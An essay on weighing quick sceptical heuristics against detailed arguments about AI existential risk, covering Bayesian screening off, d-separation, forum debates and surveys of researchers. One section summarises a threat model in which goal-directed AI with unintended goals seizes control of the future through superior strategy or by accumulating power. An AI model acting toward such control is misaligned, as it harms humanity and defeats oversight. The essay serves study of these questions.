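# Quick heuristics and detailed arguments in judging AI existential risk

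## The question and the terms it uses

AI existential risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. People who first hear of it usually start with the quick tests everybody uses on unfamiliar claims, such as whether it sounds like science fiction, whether earlier prophets of doom were wrong, and whether the people making the claim have something to gain. A first-pass heuristic is a test of this kind, which a person can apply to a claim or a whole field without studying its arguments. A technical argument is a detailed, step-by-step case in which a reader can check each premise and inference. Sceptics and believers disagree about how much the heuristics should still count once somebody has read the technical arguments.

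### An exchange on LessWrong

One short thread on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, covers much of that disagreement. On 3 May 2023 Christopher King posted *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), in which he tried to turn a gut reaction into something people could examine. He granted that good technical arguments against the risk exist, but thought the most popular reply in the wider world was that the idea is ridiculous. He suspected that nobody reaches a really low probability of doom any other way. So he broke "it is ridiculous" into separate arguments, attributed them to an imaginary sceptic called Bob, and judged the result "extremely strong".

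King still found the case for the risk stronger than the ridicule, or at least as strong. He wanted to know the track record of arguments that seem ridiculous but have no good rebuttal, and four days earlier he had asked the forum how accurate they have been.

One commenter accepted the heuristics only for a "first-pass judgement of a field". The commenter wrote that somebody who has engaged with the arguments should either have found a real disagreement about an assumption or an inference, or move considerably towards thinking that the advocates may be right. The commenter did not expect everyone to engage, but was tired of people who offer the heuristics as "slam-dunks" instead of engaging.

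Another reply argued that the technical arguments should "(mostly) screen off" the heuristics, meaning that a person who knows the arguments should hardly change her estimate because of the heuristics. The phrase alludes to *Argument Screens Off Authority*, an essay about how much a speaker's authority should count once the listener knows the speaker's reasons. King thought this overrated the arguments and underrated the heuristic, and he cited the Marxist case for capitalism's collapse as a warning. Later in the thread, he put the risk at about 60%, although the most alarming theory he knew implied 99%.

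The thread leaves three answers to choose from:

- Heuristics can settle the matter, so that a sceptic may dismiss the risk without reading anything.
- Heuristics only decide whether to read. Afterwards the arguments take over.
- Heuristics keep some weight even after reading, because a convincing argument can still be wrong.

Nobody quoted so far holds that heuristics can settle the matter. King attributes that view to the wider public, and a month later he argued against one version of it in *Current AI harms are also sci-fi* (2023), pointing out that anyone who rejects future dangers because they come from science fiction would have had to reject many of the harms that AI already does. Outright dismissals are easy to find but harder to classify. In remarks that Techdirt reprinted, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, described the questions in an open letter about AI, including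 whether to risk losing control of civilisation, as "nonsense" and "ridiculous". He also argued that such talk makes it harder to deal with present harms. The word "ridiculous" may express a gut reaction or summarise a judgement reached after a lot of reading, and a listener often cannot tell which.

The other two answers are closer than the tone of the thread suggests. The commenter who spoke of screening off wrote "mostly" twice, which concedes that heuristics keep some weight once the detailed arguments are considered. King thinks they keep a great deal. Their dispute is more tractable than most disputes about AI risk because they disagree about an amount, and one can ask how much weight each heuristic keeps.

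In this report, engaging with an argument means following it well enough to restate it and to name the premise or step one rejects, if any, so skimming it and feeling unmoved is not enough.

### Thirteen heuristics

Before King's list, David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, posted eight heuristics in 2019 on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI safe, to explain why so many of his colleagues ignored the subject. He argued that considering an argument at all takes considerable attention, and that a person who considers every alarming story will end up fixed on some arbitrary possibility or let huge imagined stakes make up for a tiny probability. People therefore need some filter, but the case for AI takeover fails many filters that work well elsewhere, and he acknowledged that its proponents can look like flat-earthers at first glance.

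The table below gives Krueger's eight and King's five. The grouping is by what each heuristic examines.

| What it examines | The heuristic | From |
|---|---|---|
| The people making the claim | Only outsiders such as Elon Musk voice this concern, not experts. | Krueger |
| The people making the claim | Advocates gain status or donations if the listener believes them. | King |
| The people making the claim | Most of the discussion happens online, which has a strong bias towards the negative. | King |
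| Similar past claims | Every new technology had its alarmists, and then the world got better. | Krueger |
| Similar past claims | Extreme predictions deserve suspicion, because reality tends to be more mundane. | Krueger |
| Similar past claims | The idea comes from Hollywood, which chooses premises that entertain. | Krueger |
| Similar past claims | Humanity's consumption has grown for 12,000 years, and doom would break the trend. | King |
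| Similar past claims | Even very good theories often fail, in ways that nobody expected. | King |
| Similar past claims | Bad ideas rarely reach the listener unless fiction carries them, so an idea from fiction is more likely to be a bad one. | King |
| The quality of the case | Nobody can explain concretely how the disaster would happen. | Krueger |
| The quality of the case | No test could show the belief to be false. | Krueger |
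| The quality of the case | The systems that a researcher trains (in 2019) are far too dumb to outwit anyone. | Krueger |
| The quality of the case | The danger is too far off for anyone to anticipate specific problems. | Krueger |

The categories overlap. Krueger's complaint about Hollywood is partly about people, since it implies that film-makers rather than researchers thought of the danger. His heuristic about testing also relies on history, because his imagined sceptic adds that untestable beliefs have a poor record. The lists are also incomplete, as Krueger said of his own. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* includes many of the same points (failed predictions of upheaval, resemblance to fiction, ulterior motives) and adds an argument from finance that superintelligence is probably not imminent if markets are efficient and their prices show no sign that it is.

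Still, the grouping is useful because reading an argument has a different effect in each case. A reader who wonders whether there is a concrete account of the disaster can look for one in the text. An advocate's motives are not in the text, but they matter mainly as a clue to whether the reasoning is sound, and the reader can now check the reasoning directly. It is less obvious that reading helps at all with the record of past theories, since many failed theories also read well.

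When somebody re-posted Krueger's list on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good using evidence and calculation, a commenter objected that some of the heuristics were "intentional strawmen". The commenter, who claimed to be "one of the more senior AGI safety researchers" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can), said that Krueger did not believe, for instance, that only outsiders were worried. The commenter suggested making the good heuristics actually good, and found the mocking tone off-putting enough to want to leave the conversation.

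The complaint has some force, but Krueger had said openly that he was writing from the point of view of somebody with very little exposure to the ideas, and that many of these reactions rested on misunderstandings, including factual mistakes about what experts think. Somebody else replied that even the strawmen match what many people believe. The most useful suggestion in the thread was to separate heuristics that rest on a mistake from those that point to a real difficulty in finding out the truth. "It's not empirically testable" does both to some extent. If it means that we should trust only what experiments have already confirmed, it would rule out nearly every warning about the future. But people do better work when they get quick feedback, which they can't get on a problem that allows only one attempt.

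The strawmen are less interesting for the question about reading. "Only outsiders worry about this" is a factual claim, and a list of worried experts refutes it without any theory of evidence. Heuristics with a sound factual basis are harder to judge. Advocates do have something to gain, and past alarms often did prove false. A sceptic who cites these facts has real evidence, and the dispute is over how much weight that evidence should have for somebody who has also studied the case.

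### The case itself

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) set out the argument in three steps before raising objections to it. The first step is that superhuman AI systems, if people build them, will probably be goal-directed, meaning roughly that they will push towards particular outcomes. Such systems are worth money, training may produce them even when nobody intends it, and there are theoretical reasons to think that a somewhat goal-directed system will become more so. The second step is that the outcomes these systems aim at will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to specify human goals for a machine or how to ensure that training instils the intended ones. Most other goals give a system reason to control everything it can, and a goal such as maximising a company's revenue could serve the company well for a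 while before it did visible harm. The third step is that such systems could take control of the future from humans, quickly through superior technology and strategy, or gradually by accumulating wealth and power.

A more compressed version comes from the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*. Its premises are that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must think that one of the premises fails, and the paper describes four ways in which that could happen. Scientific barriers might stop progress, or humanity might ban the research. Failing that, powerful systems might have goals that lead them to leave humanity alone, or people might reliably detect and disable the ones that do not. (By survival Cappelen and colleagues mean survival over a few thousand years, and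 they count near-extinction and the loss of all meaningful human choice as failures to survive. AI systems that hold political power but leave people free in their private lives do not count.)

This format shows what the heuristics leave out. "Past doomsayers were wrong" implies that the conclusion is probably false but doesn't identify which premise is false. A sceptic who has engaged with the detailed argument can say, for example, that she expects a scientific plateau, and others can then dispute that claim. Cappelen and colleagues also want to shift the burden of proof. They argue that while stories of destruction can be called speculative, each story of survival may be speculative too. This is a fair point against a sceptic who is certain of survival, but it is weaker against one who treats survival as the default and asks for strong evidence before expecting anything else. Whether she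 is justified in starting there is a question about priors.

### Priors and likelihood ratios

A woman gets an email saying that her bank has locked her account. In her experience, one such email in five is genuine. That 20% is her prior, the probability she gives the claim before she considers the particular evidence. She took it from a base rate, the share of claims in some class that turned out to be true. The class she used, emails about locked accounts, is her reference class. If she had chosen a different class, such as emails from this particular address, her prior might have been very different.

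Now she notices a spelling mistake in the first line. To know what it is worth she needs two conditional probabilities, that is, probabilities of one thing on the assumption that another is true. Suppose that 5% of genuine emails contain such a mistake and 40% of fraudulent ones do. The likelihood ratio is the first figure divided by the second. It measures how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

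P(mistake | genuine) / P(mistake | fraudulent) = 0.05 / 0.40 = 1/8

Under Bayes' rule, she multiplies her prior odds by this ratio. Her odds that the email was genuine were 1 to 4, and they become 1 to 32, a probability of about 3%. Counting gives the same result. Of 1,000 such emails, 200 are genuine and 10 of those contain a mistake, while 800 are fraudulent and 320 of those contain one. So of the 330 emails with a mistake, only 10 are genuine.

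A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the probability of a claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged, however impressive the evidence feels. The blog post *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019) contains an example of a ratio of 1. If a reader finds false arguments in some field just as convincing as true ones, then his being convinced by an argument is no evidence that it is true.

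First-pass heuristics fit the same scheme. Sounding like science fiction counts against a claim only if false claims sound that way more often than true ones do. A commenter on King's post objected that if writers pick ideas because they look cool, and looking cool has nothing to do with coming true, then the resemblance to fiction should not change anyone's mind in either direction. King would presumably reply with his point about which ideas reach the listener. The argument is then about the ratio between how often false and true claims sound like science fiction, rather than whether the idea feels silly, and one could try to estimate that ratio from past cases.

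At 3%, the woman could delete the email, as many people would. She would then be letting heuristics settle the matter. She could also phone the bank. If the clerk looks up her account and confirms both the lock and the email, the spelling mistake is evidence only of the bank's poor proofreading and has no further bearing on her account. People who think that heuristics only decide whether to read an argument expect a technical argument to work rather like that call. King doubts this because clever arguments about the future are often wrong, while a bank clerk with the account on the screen very rarely is.

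## How an argument can make authority redundant

The phone call to the bank is an example of a general pattern. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and has long warned about AI, described it in December 2007 in *Argument Screens Off Authority*. The essay is not about AI, but the heuristic it examines, trust in the speaker's authority, is a simple one to start with.

### Four speakers

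A man called Arthur hears surprising claims from four people. Barry, a famous geologist, makes a claim about rocks without giving reasons, and Arthur thinks it 90% likely to be true. Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent with a long arrest record and occasional psychotic episodes, makes an equally counterintuitive claim about rocks, and Arthur thinks it 10% likely. David supports a claim about physics with a detailed explanation and references, and Arthur thinks it 90% likely. Ernie makes an equally surprising claim about physics, but his argument requires several leaps of faith, and Arthur thinks it 10% likely. David and Ernie both say they could not give anyone a better explanation.

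So far the two pairs look alike, since in each Arthur has one strong clue and one weak clue and ends up with the same two numbers. Yudkowsky then lets Arthur ask for the missing information. Barry and Charles each give a full technical case, and the cases are equally good, with accurate references. David and Ernie turn out to have roughly the same credentials, whether strong or weak. Barry now has at most a minor advantage over Charles, while David stays far ahead of Ernie. Authority therefore adds very little once someone knows the whole argument, although someone who knows only the authority still has reason to hear the argument.

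Yudkowsky says this only works under two conditions. Arthur must know enough to understand the technical cases, since otherwise they are "just impressive noises" and he must still trust the speaker. The argument must also contain everything that persuaded the speaker, including each inferential step and any authorities the speaker relied on. The economist Robin Hanson replied in a comment that people very rarely hear a case that complete.

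### Why 90% and 9% are not enough

Yudkowsky argues that probability theory can account for the difference between authority and argument, and he uses a puzzle to explain how. Suppose that learning one fact would lead somebody to give a hypothesis a 90% probability, and learning another fact instead would lead her to give it 9%. She can't work out from those two figures what probability to give it after learning both facts, even if she also knows the prior, because the answer depends on how the facts are related.

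His example is a pavement with a sprinkler beside it. The sprinkler runs for ten minutes at a time, and the pavement is slippery from one minute after it starts until just after it stops. If the sprinkler is on, then, the pavement is slippery with probability 90%. The sprinkler is on for a tenth of the night, so if all we know is that it is night, the probability is 9%. If we know that it is night and that the sprinkler is on, the probability is 90%, exactly as if nobody had mentioned the night:

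P(slippery | night, sprinkler) = P(slippery | sprinkler)

The night was informative only as evidence about the sprinkler. Another fact could also give 9% on its own but combine differently with the sprinkler. For example, a neighbour might occasionally spread grit on the pavement, and a gritted pavement might be slippery 9% of the time whether or not it is wet. The chance of a slippery pavement would still be 90% given the sprinkler alone and 9% given the grit alone, but it would be 9% given both.

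The same goes for someone who hears that a respected researcher takes AI risk seriously and that most prophecies of doom have failed. Averaging the two impressions would be as arbitrary as averaging 90% and 9%. She has to ask how each fact bears on the claim, and whether one of them matters only as evidence of something she already knows.

### Screening off and d-separation

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach named this relation "screening off" in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) uses a barometer as one illustration. A storm often follows a drop in the barometer's mercury, but barometers don't affect the weather. A fall in atmospheric pressure causes both the drop and the storm. The pressure screens off the barometer from the storm because, once we know the pressure has fallen, the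 reading doesn't change how likely a storm is, even if the barometer is broken and the mercury stays put.

Reichenbach also applied the idea to chains of causes. According to Glymour's reconstruction in *As Time Goes By*, Reichenbach defined an event as lying causally between two others only if it screens off one from the other. For example, the sprinkler lies causally between the night and the slippery pavement.

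For anything more complicated than three events in a row, people need a general rule, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl supplied one. In *Probabilistic Reasoning* (2019), Pearl cites his own book of 1988 for it, the same book that Yudkowsky tells readers to start with. The rule applies to causal graphs, in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. Its name is d-separation, where the "d" stands for "directional". The definition in *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000), on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, starts from paths. A path is any unbroken run of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A collider is a variable at which two arrows on the path meet head to head, so that it is a common effect of its neighbours. Given a set of variables whose values we know, a path between two other variables is blocked if either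 of these is true:

- The path goes through a known variable that is not a collider on it.
- The path goes through a collider, and we know neither the collider nor anything further downstream that it causes.

If the known variables block every path between two other variables, those two are d-separated, and learning about one gives us no further information about the other.

The condition about colliders is easier to understand with Yudkowsky's dice example, in which two independent causes become connected once we know their common effect. Two people each roll a die, and a third adds up the numbers. If we hear only that the first die shows a 6, we learn nothing about the second. If we also hear that the sum is 7, we know that the second die shows a 1.

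*Causal Networks* (Verma and Pearl, 2013) showed that the rule never declares two variables independent when they are not, provided the graph was built from correct information about what depends on what. According to *On the Logic of Causal Models* (Geiger and Pearl, 2013), no other criterion finds more of the valid independences. A person who accepts a graph can therefore read the independences off it without knowing any probabilities. But the theorems don't establish whether the graph is right, and most disputes about arguments and authority are about how to draw it.

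Yudkowsky draws it like this:

truth → argument → expert belief

If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it. Experts come across those arguments and change their minds, or at least, he adds, they do so "in theory". A listener who knows only that an expert believes the claim can reason backwards: there is probably some good argument behind the belief, even if she can't tell what it is, and so the claim is probably true. If she knows the argument itself, she has blocked the only path between the expert's belief and the truth, and it follows that

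P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

The equation applies to evidence that bears on the claim only through the argument. Expert opinion may be evidence of this kind, but a base rate is not obviously so, because it is a fact about other claims and has a different place in the graph.

In a sequel, *Hug the Query*, Yudkowsky used the equation to argue for seeking evidence as near as possible to the original question, because such evidence screens off more of the rest. When the Wright brothers said their plane would fly, someone relying on authority would have trusted Lord Kelvin, an eminent physicist, over two bicycle mechanics who were amateur physicists. Someone who could follow both sides' calculations had much less reason to care who had made them, though Yudkowsky suspects that Kelvin had no calculations, only incredulity. Anyone who saw the plane fly hardly needed calculations.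 With AI existential risk, nobody can get such direct evidence in time for it to help. Experiments can test some of the premises, but for the claim as a whole, a careful argument may be about the closest evidence a reader can get.

### The chain in numbers

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.5. A good argument for it exists with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. An expert who looks into the matter endorses the claim with probability 0.9 if there is a good argument and 0.3 if there is none. These numbers are invented, but any others with the same structure would show the same pattern.

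The expert can endorse a true claim in two ways, with a good argument or without one, and the same goes for a false claim:

P(endorses | true) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

P(endorses | false) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

With a prior of 0.5, the probability that an endorsed claim is true is 0.78 / (0.78 + 0.42), or 0.65. For example, if half of 1,000 claims are true, 390 true claims and 210 false ones would be endorsed, so 65% of the 600 endorsed claims would be true.

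| What the listener knows | True claims | False claims | Share that is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert endorses it | 390 | 210 | 65% |
| There is a good argument | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| There is a good argument and the expert endorses it | 360 | 90 | 80% |
| There is a good argument and the expert does not endorse it | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| There is no good argument and the expert endorses it | 30 | 120 | 20% |

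On its own, the expert's endorsement raises the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 65%, because the expert is about 1.9 times as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one (0.78 / 0.42). For a listener who already has the good argument, neither an endorsement nor a refusal changes the probability. Given a good argument, the expert endorses true and false claims equally often, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.9, or 1.

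An endorsement doesn't make the argument behind it redundant. A listener who has heard only the endorsement is 65% confident in the claim, and she will go up to 80% if the argument turns out to be good or down to 20% if it turns out to be bad. This is the same asymmetry as the one between Barry and David, and it follows from Bayes' rule alone.

A listener could easily make the mistake of treating the argument and the endorsement as independent. She would then multiply their likelihood ratios, 4 and about 1.9, and arrive at roughly 88%. This would count the argument twice, once when she read it and once when she heard from the man it had convinced. She could make the same mistake on a larger scale with a long list of eminent people who all believe something because of the same book.

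### When the expert knows more than the argument contains

"In practice you can never completely eliminate reliance on authority," Yudkowsky wrote, and he gave two reasons. A good authority is more likely than a lesser one to know of any counter-evidence that exists, and hearing the evidence the lesser authority did consider doesn't make up for what they may have missed. Arguments are also very hard to reduce to pure mathematics, and judging how strong a step is may take intuitions that nobody can copy without the authority's thirty years of experience.

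Suppose we change the example so that the expert knows something the argument leaves out, which helps him spot good arguments for false conclusions. Given a good argument, he still endorses a true claim with probability 0.9, but a false one with probability only 0.6. Without a good argument, he endorses a claim with probability 0.3, as before.

He endorses 360 of the 400 true claims with good arguments, and he now endorses 60 of the 100 false ones. A listener who has both the argument and the endorsement should therefore believe the claim with probability 360/420, or about 86%, compared with 80% from the argument alone. This is partial screening, because the endorsement still raises the probability after she has heard the argument, but by less than it would have alone. Its likelihood ratio is about 2.2 without the argument and 1.5 with it.

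The expert's refusal to endorse a claim has a larger effect. He turns down 40 of the 400 true claims with good arguments and 40 of the 100 false ones, so a listener who learns that he has examined a good argument and still won't endorse the claim should drop from 80% confidence to 50%, which is where she started. On these numbers, one well-informed dissenter cancels the effect of the argument. A sceptic could fairly use this result, as long as the dissenter has examined the argument. It doesn't apply to a professor who calls the risk ridiculous without having read the case for it, even if he is distinguished.

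When there is no good argument, the expert endorses true and false claims equally often, so his opinion adds no evidence about whether a claim is true. Screening can therefore hold when the argument is bad even if it fails when the argument is good. Glymour finds this ambiguity in Reichenbach, who sometimes uses the term to mean independence at every value of the middle variable and sometimes independence at only one particular value.

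Once an expert has given an argument, how much their authority should still count depends on how much they know that the argument leaves out. Yudkowsky thinks it should usually count a little. He says people should give slightly more credence to a statement about Bayesian probability from E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who wrote classic work on the subject, than to the same statement from Yudkowsky, because fifty more years of experience "should not count for literally zero influence". But he thinks this advantage matters only when everything else is equal, and that a stronger argument easily overcomes it. He draws the moral that "algebra trumps authority" from a minor error he once found in one of Jaynes's books.

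Algebra is the most favourable case he could have chosen, because a derivation puts everything relevant on the page, and a reader who checks it has what Jaynes had. The theory doesn't guarantee that the expert's advantage will be slight in other subjects. If the expert in the example endorsed only one in ten false claims that had good arguments, instead of six in ten, his endorsement and the argument together would give a 97% probability that the claim is true. The case for AI existential risk relies on guesses about how future systems will be trained and what goals they will have, so it seems less like algebra than like subjects where an argument leaves out much of what an expert knows. It is also unclear whether anyone has thirty years of relevant experience.

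A partial remedy is to ask the expert what else he knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a similar situation with causes. If two events have two separate common causes, knowing both causes screens off one event from the other, but knowing only one leaves the events correlated. Likewise, if the expert names counter-evidence that he looked for and did not find, the listener can add its absence to the argument, and the expert's authority then adds less. This should work well for facts, but it will work badly for judgements that an expert can make but can't explain.

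### Could authority screen off argument instead?

A commenter on the essay liked its conclusion but found nothing in the text to support it. The commenter wrote that one could rearrange some of the words and argue just as plausibly that authority screens off evidence.

This is arithmetically correct. If the labels in the original example are swapped, the expert believes true claims with probability 0.8 and false ones with probability 0.2, and produces a good argument with probability 0.9 if he believes the claim and 0.3 if he does not. The claim's probability is then 80% given the expert's belief alone, 65% given a good argument alone, and 80% given both, so the argument adds nothing for someone who already knows what the expert believes.

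Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that experts come to believe things because of arguments, which places the argument between truth and belief. A chain from truth through argument to belief obeys the same screening equation as its reverse, and Glymour notes that Reichenbach could not tell a chain from its reverse either. If belief is in the middle instead, belief screens off the argument from the truth.

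Sometimes an expert sees the answer first and finds the reasons afterwards. A mechanic listens to an engine and knows that a bearing has gone. When the customer asks why, he puts together a good explanation. The order is truth → belief → argument, so a customer who trusts the mechanic's ear learns little from how well he explains himself. Intuitions built up over decades, which Yudkowsky lists as an exception, can also work this way.

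Sometimes neither the argument nor the expert's belief screens off the other. If an expert has never seen the argument but has run an experiment of his own, the truth affects the argument and his belief by separate routes, so a listener should count both at full strength. With the figures from the original example, 88% would then be the right answer rather than a mistake.

In a less obvious and probably more common arrangement, how convincing an argument seems may depend partly on whether its conclusion is true and partly on how skilfully the speaker presents it. Convincingness is then a collider, like the sum of the dice, so once a listener feels convinced, the speaker's skill becomes evidence about whether the claim is true. If a clumsy speaker convinces her, the truth of the claim is probably part of the reason. A brilliant speaker might have convinced her even if the claim were false.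 Her knowledge of the speaker therefore still helps her to judge the argument after she has heard it.

Philosophers have considered a related reversal, in which a person's judgement makes her own evidence redundant. In *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, Weatherson (2009) argues against a principle he calls "Judgments Screen Evidence", although many popular theories in epistemology depend on it. The principle is that if someone makes a rational judgement from some evidence, and knows that she based it on that evidence, the judgement takes the evidence's place and she should not count the evidence again. Weatherson's argument concerns a person's judgement of her own evidence, so it does not directly address the commenter's point, which was about other people's authority.

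A better answer is that a complete reversal requires a strong assumption. For belief to screen off argument entirely, the truth must affect the quality of the argument only through what the speaker believes. A speaker with a false belief would then be able to argue for it as well as a speaker with a true one. That is hard to imagine in algebra, where a false result needs a wrong step that a competent reader can find. It is easier to imagine in forecasts about whole societies, such as King's example of the Marxist case against capitalism. If clever people in some field can argue equally well for true and false conclusions, the truth has almost no direct effect on the quality of their arguments. The expert's opinion doesn't automatically deserve more weight as a result, since it may rest on the same arguments, but a reader who has studied those arguments has much less reason to set her other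 evidence aside.

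## Heuristics about the people making the claim

A sceptic can use three heuristics about the people making the claim without reading any papers on AI risk: only outsiders worry, the advocates gain money or status if others believe them, and the field attracts people who already believed in the danger. Krueger's and King's lists include the first two, and the third is a common addition. If Yudkowsky's graph is right, a complete argument, fully understood, should screen off all three, meaning they would add no further evidence about whether the claim is true.

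### Where each heuristic sits in the graph

"Only outsiders worry" is an appeal to expert belief. In the earlier example, learning that the expert does not endorse a claim lowers its probability from 50% to about 28%. The expert's view makes no difference to a listener who already has a good argument, unless the expert knows something that the argument leaves out.

A motive is not evidence about AI, because a charity that lives on donations has the same reason to raise an alarm whether or not the alarm is justified. The motive matters because it gives a second explanation for the charity's statement. In the causal graph, arrows run from both the argument and the motive to the statement, which makes the statement a collider. Once we have heard the statement, learning about the motive should make us less confident that a good argument lies behind it.

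Suppose the earlier figures for how often true and false claims have good arguments still hold, and anyone who has a good argument speaks up with probability 0.9. Without a good argument, a disinterested person speaks up with probability 0.1, and a person with money at stake with probability 0.7. The claim is then 74% likely to be true if the disinterested person makes it and 54% likely if the person with money at stake does. A listener who has examined the argument and found it good should consider the claim 80% likely in both cases.

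The true-believer heuristic is about who chooses to study a subject. When the philosophers Bourget and Chalmers surveyed their profession in 2009, about 72% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with about 15% of all the philosophers who answered. Perhaps the specialists know better arguments, but religious people are also more likely to choose the subject. Audiences can be self-selected too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to an event at Harvard put the risk at 50% on average before it began, while the median AI researcher had answered a similar question with 5% in 2023. (The paper also mentions differences in wording and two years of AI progress as possible reasons for the gap.) If the members of a field would believe a claim whether or not it was true, their agreement has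 a likelihood ratio of 1. King's remark that online discussion favours the negative also describes a selection effect. Selection doesn't affect whether an argument is valid, so a reader who can check the steps needn't ask why their author took up the subject.

### What survives the reading

Motives and recruitment also affect which arguments people make and how hard they look for counter-evidence. A reader can check every line of an argument without learning what its author failed to look for.

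To extend the example, suppose serious counter-evidence exists for 10% of the 400 true claims that have good arguments and for 60% of the 100 false ones. A disinterested author would find and report it 80% of the time, and an author with a stake only 20% of the time. The claims with no reported counter-evidence would then be 368 true and 52 false if the author is disinterested, and 392 true and 88 false if the author has a stake.

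| What the listener has | Speaker without a stake | Speaker with a stake |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 74% | 54% |
| A good argument, with nothing relevant left out | 80% | 80% |
| A good argument whose author may have missed counter-evidence and mentions none | 88% | 82% |

The motive made a difference of 20 percentage points before the listener had the argument and makes a difference of 6 points afterwards, so the argument only partly screens off the motive. The listener can remove most of the remaining difference by reading the critics, because if capable critics have looked for flaws in the argument and found none, it hardly matters that the author was reluctant to look.

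Someone looking for critics of the case for AI risk would find some inside the field, such as Grace, and others outside it. But self-selection probably reduces the number of critics too, because somebody who finds the idea silly is unlikely to spend a year refuting it. Some of the best objections may therefore never have been written down.

### Who is worried in 2026

In April 2023, the outsider heuristic still had some basis in fact. The White House press secretary had recently laughed at a question about AI killing everyone, and Krueger (2023) complained in *Facing AI extinction* that many AI researchers were downplaying the danger.

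On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories, who included senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, signed it. The Decoder pointed out that the text does not call for a pause and that the signatories disagree among themselves. The statement is therefore good evidence that insiders fear losing control of what they build, but much weaker evidence about how many expect extinction.

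Two months later, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered the methods behind modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They argue that AI systems which do AI research could compress years of progress into months, and that humans might irreversibly lose control of the result. According to 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협*, they write that at the extreme this could mean extinction. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) noted that they also accept that hardware limits, tasks that are hard to automate or diminishing returns could prevent such an explosion. The authors from the companies signed in a personal capacity.

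Some insiders give numerical estimates of the risk. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" in an interview quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

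Surveys are a better guide to what a profession thinks than famous names are. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round of several surveys by the research group AI Impacts. Of the 2,778 researchers who took part, 1,321 estimated the probability of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. In the next round, which dates from December 2024 but was published only in September 2026, 1,489 people answered, with a median of 10% and a mean of 18%, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Only about a tenth of those invited to the survey responded, so the median would be too high if worried researchers were more likely to reply.

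Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how AI Impacts framed its question about extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the group randomly assigned respondents to three wordings in 2023, and that the median answer to each was 5% or 10%. This is a decent answer about wording, but all three versions raised the idea of extinction. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London avoided that by asking more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. The team reported in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that most did not name an existential threat. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% of respondents to the same survey thought that AI had more benefits than risks, and 9% thought the reverse.

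These results are compatible. A researcher can give extinction a probability of 5% and still worry more about disinformation, which she considers certain. But not every alarming survey supports the case for existential risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 out of 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual, but a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development, but people can want that because they worry about jobs or cyberattacks.

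Even after these deductions, it is false that only outsiders worry. Someone who defers to experts instead of reading the arguments should be somewhat concerned, and perhaps put the risk at 5% or 10%. Deference doesn't justify calling the risk negligible unless she has a reason to prefer the experts who dismiss it, and it doesn't justify near-certainty of doom either.

Some well-qualified people do dismiss the risk. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, called the fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous" in a 2023 BBC interview. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* noted that he had no part in the September paper. LeCun has debated the subject in public for years and thinks language models are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, so his dissent carries weight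 even with someone who has read the arguments. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is harder for sceptics to cite, because doubting that AI is as capable as its makers claim is different from thinking it safe. He has long argued that language models are unreliable and oversold, but he also signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest ones.

### Who counts as an expert

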